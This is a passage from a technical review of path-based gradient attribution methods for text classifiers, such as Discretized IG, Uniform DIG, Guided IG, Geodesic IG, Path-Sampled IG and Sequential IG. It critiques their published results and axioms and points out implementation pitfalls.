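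In the worked example, the straight line does better on WAE at first. IG's first point after the word is $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$, which is 0.17 from $w$. GREEDY's point is 0.21 from its nearest word, and MAXCOUNT's is 0.55 from its nearest, which is $w$ and not the anchor $p$. Because a straight line begins and ends at real tokens, IG's WAE can't exceed $L/4$, the average distance to the nearer end of a line of length $L$. DIG can only get a lower WAE than IG if its points are closer to real words in the middle of the path.

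WAE also ignores the gaps between a path's points. A path that jumps from PAD straight to the word has a WAE of zero but is a terrible approximation to any integral. A path whose points all crowd around one end is a terrible approximation too. Most of DIG's gaps seem harmless, since Sanyal and Ren found that inserting the midpoint of every segment raised WAE only from 0.227 to 0.230 for DistilBERT on one dataset, but an average over about 30 segments could still hide one long jump.

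Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on three encoder models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and three datasets of film reviews labelled positive or negative. SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes contain short review sentences, while IMDB contains full reviews. For each pairing of model and dataset, they used a separate, publicly available fine-tuned model. They tested on all 1,821 sentences in the SST2 test set and on 2,000 randomly chosen examples from each of the other two datasets.

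| Dataset | Model | WAE of IG | WAE of DIG, GREEDY | WAE of DIG, MAXCOUNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | DistilBERT | 0.344 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | 0.669 | 0.460 | 0.439 |
| SST2 | BERT | 0.302 | 0.249 | 0.173 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.379 | 0.256 | 0.255 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.708 | 0.484 | 0.470 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.333 | 0.287 | 0.190 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.230 |
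| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 0.677 | 0.465 | 0.444 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.305 | 0.251 | 0.178 |

DIG reduced WAE in every case, by 33 to 43 per cent with MAXCOUNT and by 5 to 33 per cent with GREEDY. Its points are therefore closer to real words, as intended, but still some distance from any of them. WAE is best compared only within a row, because different models' embeddings may be on different scales. This could explain why RoBERTa's WAE under DIG is higher than BERT's under IG. Dividing WAE by the typical distance between neighbouring word embeddings would make the models comparable.

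MAXCOUNT has the lower WAE in all nine rows, which is surprising because GREEDY is meant to minimise the distance at each step. The loophole above may be one reason. MAXCOUNT gives priority to anchors that already lie between the word and PAD, so its path may get close to PAD early, and every point near PAD counts as close to a vocabulary entry.

### Does closeness explain the gains?

On log-odds, DIG beat IG in eight of the nine combinations. Sanyal and Ren attribute this to the points lying near real words, and they tested the search by replacing it with random choices. One variant draws each anchor from the whole vocabulary, and another draws it from the current word's neighbour list. Both still apply MONOTONIZE. These are the log-odds scores for DistilBERT, where lower is better and the random variants are averages over five runs:

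| Path | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.950 | −0.446 | −0.424 |
| DIG, random anchor from the vocabulary | −1.217 | −0.834 | −0.474 |
| DIG, random anchor from the neighbours | −1.247 | −0.854 | −0.460 |
| DIG, GREEDY | −1.222 | −0.878 | −0.501 |
| DIG, MAXCOUNT | −1.259 | −0.795 | −0.467 |

Sanyal and Ren conclude that points close to words improve the explanations and that their search rules help, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. Anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary achieved 86 per cent of the best version's gain over IG on SST2, 90 per cent on IMDB and 65 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes. On each dataset, one of the two search rules performed best, but the other did worse than at least one of the random variants. The best rule wasn't the same on every dataset, so someone who has to choose in advance may pick the worse one.

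The success of random anchors also complicates the explanation by closeness. A random anchor is a real word, but the point DIG derives from it may be far from that word. If a coordinate's values in the word, the anchor and the baseline were three independent draws from one distribution, the anchor's value would be the middle one only a third of the time. In the first step, about 512 of 768 coordinates would then get the replacement value, which doesn't depend on the anchor. The paper reports only log-odds for the random variants, not WAE, so we can't tell whether they did well because they stayed close to words or despite straying from them.

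Comparing GREEDY with MAXCOUNT is a better test of whether closeness to real words improves the scores, since the two differ only in the choice of anchor. GREEDY's points were farther from real words in all nine combinations, yet GREEDY had the better log-odds in seven. If closeness were the main influence, MAXCOUNT should have had the better log-odds in most combinations.

Changing the length of the neighbour list gives similar evidence. For DistilBERT on SST2, lengthening the list from 30 words to 500 lowered the WAE from 0.310 to 0.227, which put the points about a quarter closer to real words. The log-odds barely changed, from −1.263 to −1.259. The best log-odds, −1.277, came with a list of 100 words and a WAE of 0.276.

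Sanyal and Ren also computed the correlation between WAE and log-odds for each combination. A positive correlation means that points closer to real words tended to go with better log-odds scores.

| Model | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| DistilBERT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.00 | −0.68 | 0.22 |

The mean correlation is 0.32, or 0.45 without RoBERTa on IMDB, where DIG did worse than IG. They call this a weak correlation and say it is hard to tell whether there is a causal link. Even "weak" overstates the evidence, because each correlation is calculated from only three points (IG, GREEDY and MAXCOUNT). With three points drawn at random from unrelated normal distributions, the correlation falls outside ±0.9 about 29 per cent of the time, so the two values near 1 are not remarkable. The 0.00 for RoBERTa on SST2 looks like an error,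 because the printed scores give a correlation of 0.72, which would raise the mean to about 0.40.

Closeness to words therefore seems a poor explanation for most of DIG's gains, although it may contribute something, since random neighbours beat random words by small margins on two of the three datasets. DIG also moves some coordinates most of the way to the baseline in a single step and others only a little, which changes which gradients get the most weight. Running DIG with random vectors as anchors, with the same mean and spread as the real embeddings, could separate these effects. If those anchors also beat IG, then the gains have little to do with the vocabulary.

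### What the annotators preferred

Sanyal and Ren also asked people to rank explanations from DIG, IG and GradShap, which Enguehard's paper treats as an approximation of IG. They used DistilBERT on SST2 and BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, with 50 sentences of 5 to 25 words from each dataset. For each dataset, they showed the version of DIG that had done best on it. Annotators saw the model's prediction and the sentence with words highlighted according to their scores, and gave rank 1 to the explanation that best justified the prediction.

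DIG's average rank was significantly better than IG's on both datasets (p < 0.001 on SST2 and p < 0.0001 on Rotten Tomatoes). Sanyal and Ren conclude that people find DIG's explanations trustworthy. But the ranking measures plausibility, and DIG could have ranked higher just by highlighting more of the words that people associate with praise or criticism.

Sanyal and Ren find DIG's highlights more plausible in seven of the paper's ten sample sentences and IG's more plausible in the other three, including "the issue of faith is not explored very deeply". They warn against comparing methods on such samples and recommend automated metrics and human evaluation instead.

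### UDIG stays near the straight line

Sinha Roy and Kundu object that DIG does nothing to keep its points evenly spread or near the line between the word and the baseline. Each anchor is a neighbour of the previous one, and the path can move far from both ends. They add that the path "could even violate the monotonic conditions", as the worked example above shows for the procedure as published.

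The spacing is uneven even if the implementation carries the adjusted point forward. Suppose a coordinate's anchors are never in range. With $m = 10$, there are eight points between the word and the baseline, and the coordinate covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each. After the eighth, 43 per cent of the original distance ($0.9^8$) remains, and the path covers it in one jump to PAD. With $m = 30$, the last jump is still 39 per cent. DIG multiplies each step by the gradient at its baseline end, so it weights this whole jump by the gradient at an input made entirely of PAD tokens.

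Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients (UDIG) instead starts with evenly spaced points on the straight line between the baseline and the word. For each point, it finds the nearest vocabulary words and picks one as the anchor with GREEDY or MAXCOUNT. It then applies the same adjustment and sum as DIG. Each search starts from its own point on the line, so a strange anchor at one point can't distort the rest of the path. UDIG also replaces PAD with MASK as the baseline.

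Sinha Roy and Kundu's description leaves two decisions to the programmer. Their condition requires each point to lie between the word and the baseline, but doesn't restrict the order of neighbouring points. With a baseline coordinate of 0 and a word coordinate of 1, successive anchors at 0.5 and 0.35 would both meet the condition, even though the path turns back between them. They also say the adjustment is identical to DIG's, but don't specify which point to use as $w$. If it is always the real word, then with $m = 10$ every stray coordinate moves to nine-tenths of the word's value, even at points next to the baseline. Working from the word towards the baseline, and using the previous adjusted point as $w$, avoids both problems.

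UDIG's final word scores also differ from DIG's in scale. Sinha Roy and Kundu sum each word's coordinates to get its score, then divide the scores by their norm. This doesn't change the ranking of words within a text, but the scores no longer add up to the change in output, a property called completeness. Users who want completeness can keep the undivided scores.

### Question answering

Sinha Roy and Kundu tested sentiment classifiers and also a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are stretches of an accompanying text. The model gives every token one logit as the start of the answer and another as the end, so each answer has two outputs to explain. They sampled 950 question-answer pairs according to the length of the text and masked the top 50 per cent of the tokens, but never masked the SEP tokens that separate the question from the text.

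| Method | Comprehensiveness, start | Sufficiency, start | Comprehensiveness, end | Sufficiency, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.732 | 0.472 | 0.738 | 0.491 |
| DIG | 0.724 | 0.523 | 0.735 | 0.531 |
| UDIG | 0.742 | 0.446 | 0.751 | 0.468 |

UDIG is best in all four columns, by 0.010 to 0.026 over IG. DIG is worst in all four, so whatever helped it on sentiment didn't help here. That fits Sinha Roy and Kundu's criticism that its paths wander, and they also cite its larger integration error. But UDIG started from MASK and DIG from PAD, and the test masks tokens, so the baseline alone could account for differences this small. Masking half of a question and its text probably ruins most answers whichever half is masked, which would explain why the comprehensiveness scores are so similar. Testing a random ordering would have shown how much of the 0.74 is due to masking that many tokens, regardless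 of the attribution method.

### What the search costs

DIG needs about as many gradients as IG with the same number of points, but it also has to search for those points. For $n$ words, $m$ points and $K$ neighbours, Sanyal and Ren give a running time proportional to $nmK$. A sentence of 20 words with 30 points and 500 neighbours requires 300,000 vector comparisons. A computer can process different words and neighbours in parallel, but it has to find the points on each path in order because each search depends on the previous anchor.

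UDIG can find the anchors' neighbourhoods in any order, but its starting points aren't words, so they have no ready-made lists of nearby words. UDIG has to search the vocabulary for the words nearest to each point. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that on Rotten Tomatoes, with 30 steps for every method, DIG took twice as long as IG and UDIG took six times as long as IG.

In a comparison at equal running time, IG took 60 steps, DIG 30 and UDIG 10. UDIG still had the best log-odds and comprehensiveness. Its log-odds were better with 10 steps (−1.128) than with 30 (−1.073). Using fewer steps saves computation, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that UDIG does well by collecting many gradients near real words. Ten steps are a reasonable start for someone trying the method, provided the scores still add up to roughly the right total.

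A program can avoid much of the search time by saving each word's path and reusing it in later texts, because the path depends only on the word, the baseline and the settings. After the first few thousand reviews, few words would still need a search, and the running time should approach that of IG. The sixfold figure is therefore a reasonable guide for explaining one text with a new model, but less so for explaining a whole dataset.

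Software packages differ in how much of the path construction they handle. The gradient attribution module in Inseq, a library for explaining text generators, loads the model's vocabulary embeddings into a path builder before it runs DIG. The DIG function in tint only computes the sum and needs a finished path as input. Its documentation describes the argument as the input to explain, but the code treats successive rows as successive points on a path. A user who passes in 50 separate examples therefore gets meaningless numbers without any warning.

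### Real words don't make a real sentence

Both methods choose the anchors for each word separately. In an invented example, the first anchors for "the film was truly gorgeous" might be "a", "cinema", "being", "very" and "fabulous". Each is a real word, so the WAE before adjustment is zero, but the model has to process "a cinema being very fabulous". With DIG, the words can drift further apart at every step, because each anchor comes from the previous anchor's neighbour list, not the original word's.

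The model was trained on sentences, not single words, which weakens Sanyal and Ren's objection to IG's path points. A path can stay close to a real word at every position and still pass through texts unlike any in the model's training data. This is unavoidable near the baseline, where every position is close to PAD or MASK.

Negation could cause particular trouble. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be close together. If the path for "good" in "not good" passes close to "bad", the input at that point resembles "not bad". The gradient there may well have the opposite sign, and DIG would still add it to the score for "good".

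Sanyal and Ren acknowledge that the choice of points should reflect the meaning of the whole altered sentence, and that their search doesn't strongly enforce this. They suggest that later work could constrain the path to semantically meaningful changes. They also mention a method others had used for RNA, which learns a compressed representation of the data and draws the path there, but they thought text was too complex for it. Until someone builds a path that keeps the sentence meaningful, a simple precaution is to take a few stages of the existing path, replace each point with its nearest word, and read the resulting sentences.

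## Paths shaped by the model's gradients, and reweighted straight paths

DIG and UDIG use the vocabulary's embeddings to place their path points, without using the model's gradients. Guided IG and Geodesic IG use the gradients to determine the path. Other methods keep IG's straight line but weight some parts of it more than others. Nearly all the work on gradient-shaped and reweighted paths was done on images, and there is little evidence on text.

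### Guided IG and the noise it avoids

IG can build up large scores on a stretch of the path where the output isn't changing. Suppose two coordinates increase at the same rate, and the output's slope is +5 along one and −5 along the other. The output stays constant, but one score rises by 5 per unit of movement and the other falls by 5. Checking completeness won't reveal the problem, because the two scores cancel in the sum.

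*Guided Integrated Gradients* finds this pattern in image classifiers. For one photo, the output barely changed over the last 70 per cent of the straight line, but the gradients there stayed large. These gradients also tended to point in similar directions from step to step, so their spurious contributions added up instead of averaging out.

An ideal path would keep all contributions small, whatever their sign, by minimising

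$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\right| dt .$$

Finding it would require knowing the gradient everywhere, so Guided IG uses a greedy rule:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the coordinates that haven't reached their input values, pick the 10 per cent with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those coordinates towards their input values, and add each one's movement times its gradient to its score.
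4. Repeat until every coordinate has arrived.

Guided IG delays moving coordinates with steep slopes, because those slopes may be gentler later. The path is monotone because each coordinate either stays fixed or moves towards its final value. Guided IG therefore keeps sensitivity (a), but like other methods that adapt their path to the model, it generally loses linearity. It needs about as many gradients as IG, but for a single input it has to compute them one after another.

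The greedy rule can also be unstable. Suppose $F = x_1x_2$ and the input is $(1,1)$ again, and the rule always moves the coordinate with the smallest slope, or both if they tie. From the baseline $(0,0)$, the slopes stay equal, so the coordinates move together and score 1/2 each. From $(0.01, 0)$, the slope is 0 in direction 1 and 0.01 in direction 2, so $x_1$ moves all the way to 1 first and scores 0, and $x_2$ then scores 1. From $(0, 0.01)$, the scores swap. IG gives each coordinate about 1/2 from all three baselines.

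A variant of Guided IG makes the path return to the straight line at evenly spaced points. The paper calls these points anchors, but they have nothing to do with anchor words. Here are some of its results, where higher is better:

| Test | IG | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with regions people marked, ImageNet photos | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Agreement with regions people marked, retina scans | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |
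| Model score as top regions are revealed, ImageNet photos | 0.499 | 0.516 | 0.546 |
| Model score as top regions are revealed, Open Images photos | 0.694 | 0.634 | 0.701 |

The first two rows measure plausibility, and only the last two give much evidence about faithfulness. Without anchors, Guided IG did worse than IG on the retina scans and on one of the two faithfulness tests, so the anchors seem to matter a lot.

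Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable to Guided IG. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested six image classifiers with three faithfulness metrics. Guided IG did worse than IG on two metrics for all six models, and on the third for four models. Myana, Jha and Wu were promoting their own method, but had no obvious reason to favour IG over Guided IG.

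### Guided IG on text

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG2*, ran Guided IG on TREC, a set of questions labelled by answer type. The model was a small convolutional network, and the questions had at most 37 words. Zhuo and Ge measured how the model's confidence changed as they added words to an uninformative background, or deleted them, in order of attribution.

| Method | Adding words (higher is better) | Deleting words (lower is better) |
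|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.909 | 0.189 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.937 | 0.159 |
| Guided IG, zero baseline | 0.938 | 0.156 |
| IG, averaged over real questions as baselines | 0.940 | 0.141 |
| IG² | 0.942 | 0.140 |

Guided IG's lead over IG is tiny. Keeping the straight line and averaging over real questions helped more, especially on deletion.

IG², Zhuo and Ge's own method, builds the baseline and the path together. It starts at the input and takes small steps that bring the model's internal representation closer to that of a reference question from another class. The point where it stops becomes the baseline, and the steps in reverse become the path. Compared with IG, it assigned less attribution to "what" and "which", which open questions of almost every type, and more to words such as "drug". This result is appealing, but it only concerns how plausible the attributions look. In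 the table, IG² barely beats the simpler method of averaging over real questions.

None of this tells us how Guided IG would do on BERT. Applied unchanged, it would pick individual embedding coordinates, so halfway along the path a token's vector might have 400 coordinates from "good" and 368 from MASK. It would make more sense to move whole tokens. The program could rank tokens by

$$\left|\nabla_{e_j}F\cdot(e_j - e'_j)\right|,$$

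where $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ and $e'_j$ its baseline. This is the rate at which the output would change if only that token moved. It fits text better than the size of the gradient, because coordinate contributions that cancel within one token disappear anyway when the user adds them up.

With a MASK baseline, most points on such a path would be sentences with some words filled in and others still masked, a kind of input BERT was pretrained on. But the order in which the words are filled in would depend heavily on the gradients at the all-MASK input, and the example with $x_1x_2$ shows how much the credit can depend on that order.

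*Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration*, by Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, presents another method with a flexible path, this one for language models. It integrates along random paths from random baselines. However, the paths run through the model's attention scores, not its token embeddings, so the paper doesn't test the choices discussed here.

### Geodesic IG and its measure of length

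Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, want a path that avoids steep regions altogether. They define the length of a small step $\delta$ by how much it changes the output. The metric, the rule that assigns lengths to steps, is $G = \nabla F\,\nabla F^{\top}$, and a path has length

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(t)^{\top} G\,\gamma'(t)}\;dt = \int_0^1 \big|\nabla F(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t)\big|\,dt .$$

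A geodesic is a shortest path under such a metric, and Geodesic IG integrates gradients along it.

This definition doesn't do what Salek and Enguehard want. The integral adds up the sizes of all the rises and falls of the output along the path, so it can't be smaller than $|F(x) - F(x')|$, and any path on which the output never reverses direction reaches that minimum. If the output only rises along IG's straight line, IG already follows a geodesic, however steep the regions it crosses. Salek and Enguehard accept that geodesics aren't unique where the gradient is zero, but geodesics usually aren't unique elsewhere either.

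Their algorithms work with a different length, in which each step costs its ordinary distance times the size of the gradient. Under this rule, moving sideways through a steep region is expensive even if the output stays the same, so the path does have a reason to go around. They approximate the path in two ways:

- For inputs with few coordinates, they sample thousands of points, link each one to its nearest neighbours, and give each link a cost equal to its distance times the average gradient size along it. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest route through a network, then picks the path.
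- For images, they start from the straight line and shift its points to lower a total penalty. One part of the penalty grows with the distance from the straight line, and the other with the size of the gradient.

Two of the paper's formulas need correcting in an implementation. The penalty has a minus sign before the gradient term, which would pull the path towards steep regions. The first algorithm's attribution formula multiplies every segment's gradients by the full distance from baseline to input, but it should multiply them by that segment's own step.

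### Which axioms survive

Completeness and sensitivity (b) hold for any fixed path, so they hold here. In the image version, though, the optimiser can shift the ends of the path, so Salek and Enguehard had to add a penalty to keep them near the baseline and the input. The path need not be monotone, so sensitivity (a) can fail. Symmetry can also fail, because a symmetric function with a steep hill in the middle can have two mirror-image shortest paths around it, and using only one of them treats the two inputs differently.

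They also propose a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness:

$$\sum_i |A_i| = |F(x) - F(x')| .$$

They argue that without the axiom, a method can give one input a large positive score and another a large negative score that merely offset each other. Their theorem states that, when the gradient is non-zero along the path, a path method satisfies the axiom if and only if its path is a geodesic.

The function $F = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$ is a counterexample to the theorem. Its slopes are constant, so every path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives scores of 1 and −1/2. The absolute scores add up to 1.5, but the output changes by only 0.5. The straight line is a geodesic here because the output rises steadily along it, yet it fails the axiom. The proof assumes that a geodesic always moves in the direction of the gradient. But movement perpendicular to the gradient adds no length under the metric, and a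 path that followed the gradient from $(0,0)$ would never reach $(1,1)$.

The axiom also looks wrong for text because, together with completeness, it rules out having positive and negative scores in the same explanation. In "a dull plot but gorgeous photography", "dull" may well lower a classifier's positive-sentiment score while "gorgeous" raises it, and a faithful attribution should show both effects.

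### How well Geodesic IG works

The first experiment used a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. At several noise levels, Salek and Enguehard checked whether the points with the largest total attributions were the ones the model placed in the target crescent. A perfect score is 0.60 and chance is about 0.30. The second experiment used 100 photos and ConvNext, a large image classifier. Higher is better for all the scores below.

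| Method | Crescents | Comprehensiveness, photos | Log-odds (sign reversed), photos | Seconds per photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.299 | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |
| IG | 0.487 | 0.21 | 1.25 | about 1 |
| Guided IG | 0.361 | 0.20 | 1.18 | about 5 |
| Geodesic IG, nearest neighbours | 0.531 | – | – | – |
| Geodesic IG, optimised path | 0.504 | 0.27 | 1.44 | about 840 |

On the photos, Geodesic IG roughly doubled IG's lead over random scores in comprehensiveness. This is the best result in this section for a bent path, but it comes from one model and 100 photos, without confidence intervals. The gain also can't be credited to strict geodesics, because the optimiser minimises a different quantity. Each explanation took 14 minutes to compute.

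Salek and Enguehard list language among the areas where they haven't tested the method. A sentence's embeddings have far too many coordinates to cover with sampled points, so only the optimised path is practical. That path would need another penalty for straying from real words, because the optimisation favours flat regions, and a region may be flat because the inputs there are gibberish that the model hardly responds to.

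*Prompt Geometry* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence on the geometry itself. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues computed a related metric on the token embeddings of two small text generators. This metric measures a step by its effect on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not on a single output. They replaced one token at a time in 200 short messages to a bank's chatbot and used the metric to measure the length of the straight line between the old and new versions. For Qwen3-0.6B, the rank correlation between this length and the actual change in the model's predictions averaged 0.84, compared with 0.21 for ordinary distance between embeddings.

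Gradients at points between two tokens can be quite informative about the effect of swapping them. But Cavanagh and colleagues didn't search for shortest paths or score tokens, and swapping one token covers a much shorter distance than moving from an all-MASK text to the input. Their metric also assigns zero length to small steps in most directions. In the models they used, at any point for a 20-token message, at least 95 per cent of directions have no effect on the output to first order. Many different paths would therefore tie for shortest. Salek and Enguehard suggest adding a small penalty for ordinary distance, which would help, but a large penalty would bring back the straight line.

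### Weighting parts of the straight line

It is much cheaper to keep the straight line and multiply the gradients by a weight $g(\alpha)$ that varies along it:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

*Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) uses this general form, which reduces to IG when $g$ is 1 everywhere. The main difficulty is deciding which stretch of the line to weight more heavily.

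*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives more weight to the part of the path where the output changes fastest, on the grounds that this is where the model makes its decision. In its example image, the gradients at $\alpha = 0.02$ alone give a good explanation.

The weights can also differ between coordinates. Myana and colleagues take the change in output at each step and divide it among the coordinates in proportion to $\exp(g_i^2/\tau)$, where $g_i$ is now the gradient of coordinate $i$ and $\tau$ is a setting they mostly fix at 3. The scores still add up to the total change, but a coordinate with a gradient of zero gets a share too. For $F = x_1$ with a second input that has no effect on the output, $\tau = 3$ gives the second input 42 per cent of the credit. All coordinates also get the same sign at each step, so "dull" and "gorgeous" would again be hard to tell apart. Myana and colleagues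 tested the method only on images. I expect both problems to be serious for text, where the sign of a word's score matters and thousands of coordinates share the credit.

### Path-Sampled IG

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) address the choice of baseline in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*. They draw many baselines at random from the straight line between the original baseline and the input, run IG from each, and average the scores.

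This turns out to be a weighted version of ordinary IG. A baseline drawn at fraction $s$ of the way is the point $x' + s(x-x')$. IG from there covers only the rest of the line, so its score is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_s^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The gradient at a given $\alpha$ therefore counts only when the draw $s$ is at most $\alpha$. The probability of that is $G(\alpha)$, the cumulative distribution function of the draws. Averaging over all draws gives

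$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

With uniform draws, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$. A program can handle this case without sampling by multiplying the $k$-th of $m$ gradients by $k/m$ and adding them up as usual, which takes the same amount of compute as IG.

The first tenth of the line then carries only 1 per cent of the total weight, compared with 10 per cent in IG, and the last tenth carries 19 per cent. Giving the region near the baseline less weight could help with text, because inputs there look least like language. Liu and colleagues argue that these unfamiliar inputs distort IG's scores in large language models, and gradients near a zero baseline can also be very large.

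But the early part of the path may also be where most of the change in the model's output happens. For the earlier function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, Path-Sampled IG cuts IG's score of 1 to 0.25. If the change happened evenly over the first fifth of the path, as it roughly did for many of the Inception images, only a tenth of the score would remain. In the recurrent language model that Sundararajan and colleagues studied, the gradients at the full input, which Path-Sampled IG weights most heavily, were tiny and, in one example, about the same size for several words.

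Path-Sampled IG can also change the ranking of words. Suppose one word raises the output by 0.6 during the first tenth of the line, and another raises it by 0.2 during the last tenth, both at a steady rate. IG scores them 0.6 and 0.2, while Path-Sampled IG scores them 0.03 and 0.19.

### What is lost with completeness

IG from each drawn baseline satisfies completeness, so averaging gives

$$\sum_i A_i = F(x) - \int_0^1 F\big(x' + s(x-x')\big)\,ds$$

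for uniform draws. The scores add up to the final output minus the average output along the line. That average is a strange reference for text, because many of the drawn baselines already contain most of the input. A baseline at $s = 0.9$ is nine-tenths of the way to the real sentence.

The total can have the wrong sign. Suppose a positive review raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, but along the line the probability climbs early to 0.99 and averages 0.97. The scores then add up to 0.95 − 0.97 = −0.02, although the words raised the probability by 0.45. Sensitivity (a) can also fail, because a single changed input scores zero if the final output equals the average.

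Completeness also provided a way to check the integral. A partial check is still possible, because the forward passes that produce the gradients also give the outputs along the line. A program can average those outputs, use the average in the formula above, and compare the result with the sum of the scores.

Kamalov and colleagues present lower noise as the main benefit. They assume that the gradients have equally strong random noise all along the line, and show that uniform draws cut the variance of the scores to a third. That is correct, but the scores also shrink, by half if the gradient is otherwise constant. Simply halving every IG score would cut the variance to a quarter without improving anything. Relative to the squared scores, the variance under Path-Sampled IG in that case rises by a third. The method usefully reduces noise only if the noise is concentrated near the baseline, or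 the signal near the input.

Their experiments don't settle this, because they added artificial noise of constant strength to three simple functions of three variables and didn't test a trained model.

Path-Sampled IG works on token embeddings without changes, so it would be easy to test. Because the weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ sum to 1, subtracting the Path-Sampled scores from the IG scores gives the scores for the opposite weighting, which emphasizes gradients near the baseline. All three attributions can therefore be computed from one set of gradients. If the baseline-weighted scores did as well on removal tests as the input-weighted scores, there would be little reason to suppress the gradients near the baseline.

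## Moving one word at a time

IG, DIG and the reweighted straight paths move all the words of a text at the same time. Enguehard objects that the points on such a path can form a sentence with a different meaning from the original, or with no clear meaning. Halfway along IG's path for "the film was truly gorgeous", each of the five vectors is an equal blend of a word and MASK, so the gradient for "gorgeous" is computed on a sentence in which "film" and "truly" are also half replaced by MASK. DIG's anchor words have the same problem.

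His solution, Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG), moves one word at a time and keeps all the others at their real values. Halfway along the path for "gorgeous", the input is "the film was truly" followed by a blend of "gorgeous" and MASK. This is closer to inputs that models can handle. Marro and colleagues got coherent answers from blends inside intact sentences, although they blended two nouns rather than a noun with MASK. BERT's pretraining also masks a few words and leaves the rest in place.

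### The formula

Let $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ be the text with MASK in place of word $i$ and everything else unchanged. SIG gives coordinate $j$ of word $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^{\,i}_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^{\,i} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^{\,i})\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha .$$

This is ordinary IG with a separate baseline for each word, so a text of $N$ words needs $N$ integrals. Enguehard then adds up each word's coordinates and normalises:

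$$\mathrm{SIG}_i(x) = \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x)}{\lVert \mathrm{SIG} \rVert} .$$

As with UDIG, this step preserves the ranking of words within a text but not the units of the output. A text in which no single word matters much therefore gets scores as large as one in which the output depends on a single adjective. The SIG function in tint skips this last step and returns the raw coordinate scores. Its documentation describes PAD as the baseline, but the code uses zeros unless the user supplies another baseline.

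### The path drops out of the word's score

Only word $i$ differs between $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ and $x$. As Sundararajan and colleagues note for a single variable, completeness then assigns the whole change in output to whatever changed. For a word, this means

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i}) .$$

Enguehard gives this equation as SIG's own form of completeness, but he doesn't draw out its main consequence, that the right-hand side does not depend on the path. Before normalisation, a word's score is how far the output falls when MASK replaces that word. If masking "gorgeous" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.57, the word scores 0.38, whatever path its embedding takes from MASK.

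With exact integration, SIG ranks words in the same order as masking them one at a time, a much older method called occlusion or leave-one-out. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, derived the same identity starting from occlusion. They took the change in output when a zero replaces one feature and rewrote it as the feature's value times its average gradient while only that feature changes, which is SIG with a zero baseline and one number per word.

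Masking also takes much less computation. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits many attribution methods into one framework, notes that removing features one at a time takes only one altered input per feature, whereas exact Shapley values need every subset. Including the pass on the original text, masking $N$ words one at a time takes $N + 1$ forward passes and no gradients. For a 25-word sentence, that is 26 forward passes, while SIG with 50 steps takes 1,250 forward and 1,250 backward passes. Enguehard compared SIG with five gradient-based methods but not with plain masking, so his results can't show that the integral adds anything.

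The path still affects how attribution is split between a word's coordinates. If the two inputs of the earlier $x_1x_2$ example are coordinates of one word, the split is 1/2 and 1/2 on a straight path, and 0 and 1 if one coordinate moves first. The $L_2$ norm is 0.71 for the first split and 1 for the second, so collapsing coordinates with a norm is not equivalent to masking.

The path also affects the integration error, because a curved or uneven path may need more steps. Enguehard's code repository includes a combination of DIG and SIG that he left out of the paper. If the combination were integrated exactly along its path from the same baseline, it would give each word the same total as SIG does, so any difference between their word scores would be numerical error.

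The interpolated sentences don't affect SIG's exact word scores, which changes how to read his conclusion that keeping those sentences close to the original meaning is key to good explanations. SIG differs from IG because it measures each word's effect with the rest of the sentence present, and it needs only two real inputs to do so.

Published scores for SIG and occlusion can still differ. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested both on six text generators and got clearly different results. The differences could come from different replacement values, the way coordinates were collapsed, or integration error.

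### Words that interact

SIG does not satisfy completeness for the text as a whole, which Aghababaei and colleagues list among its drawbacks. Three small functions illustrate this, each rising from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(1,1)$.

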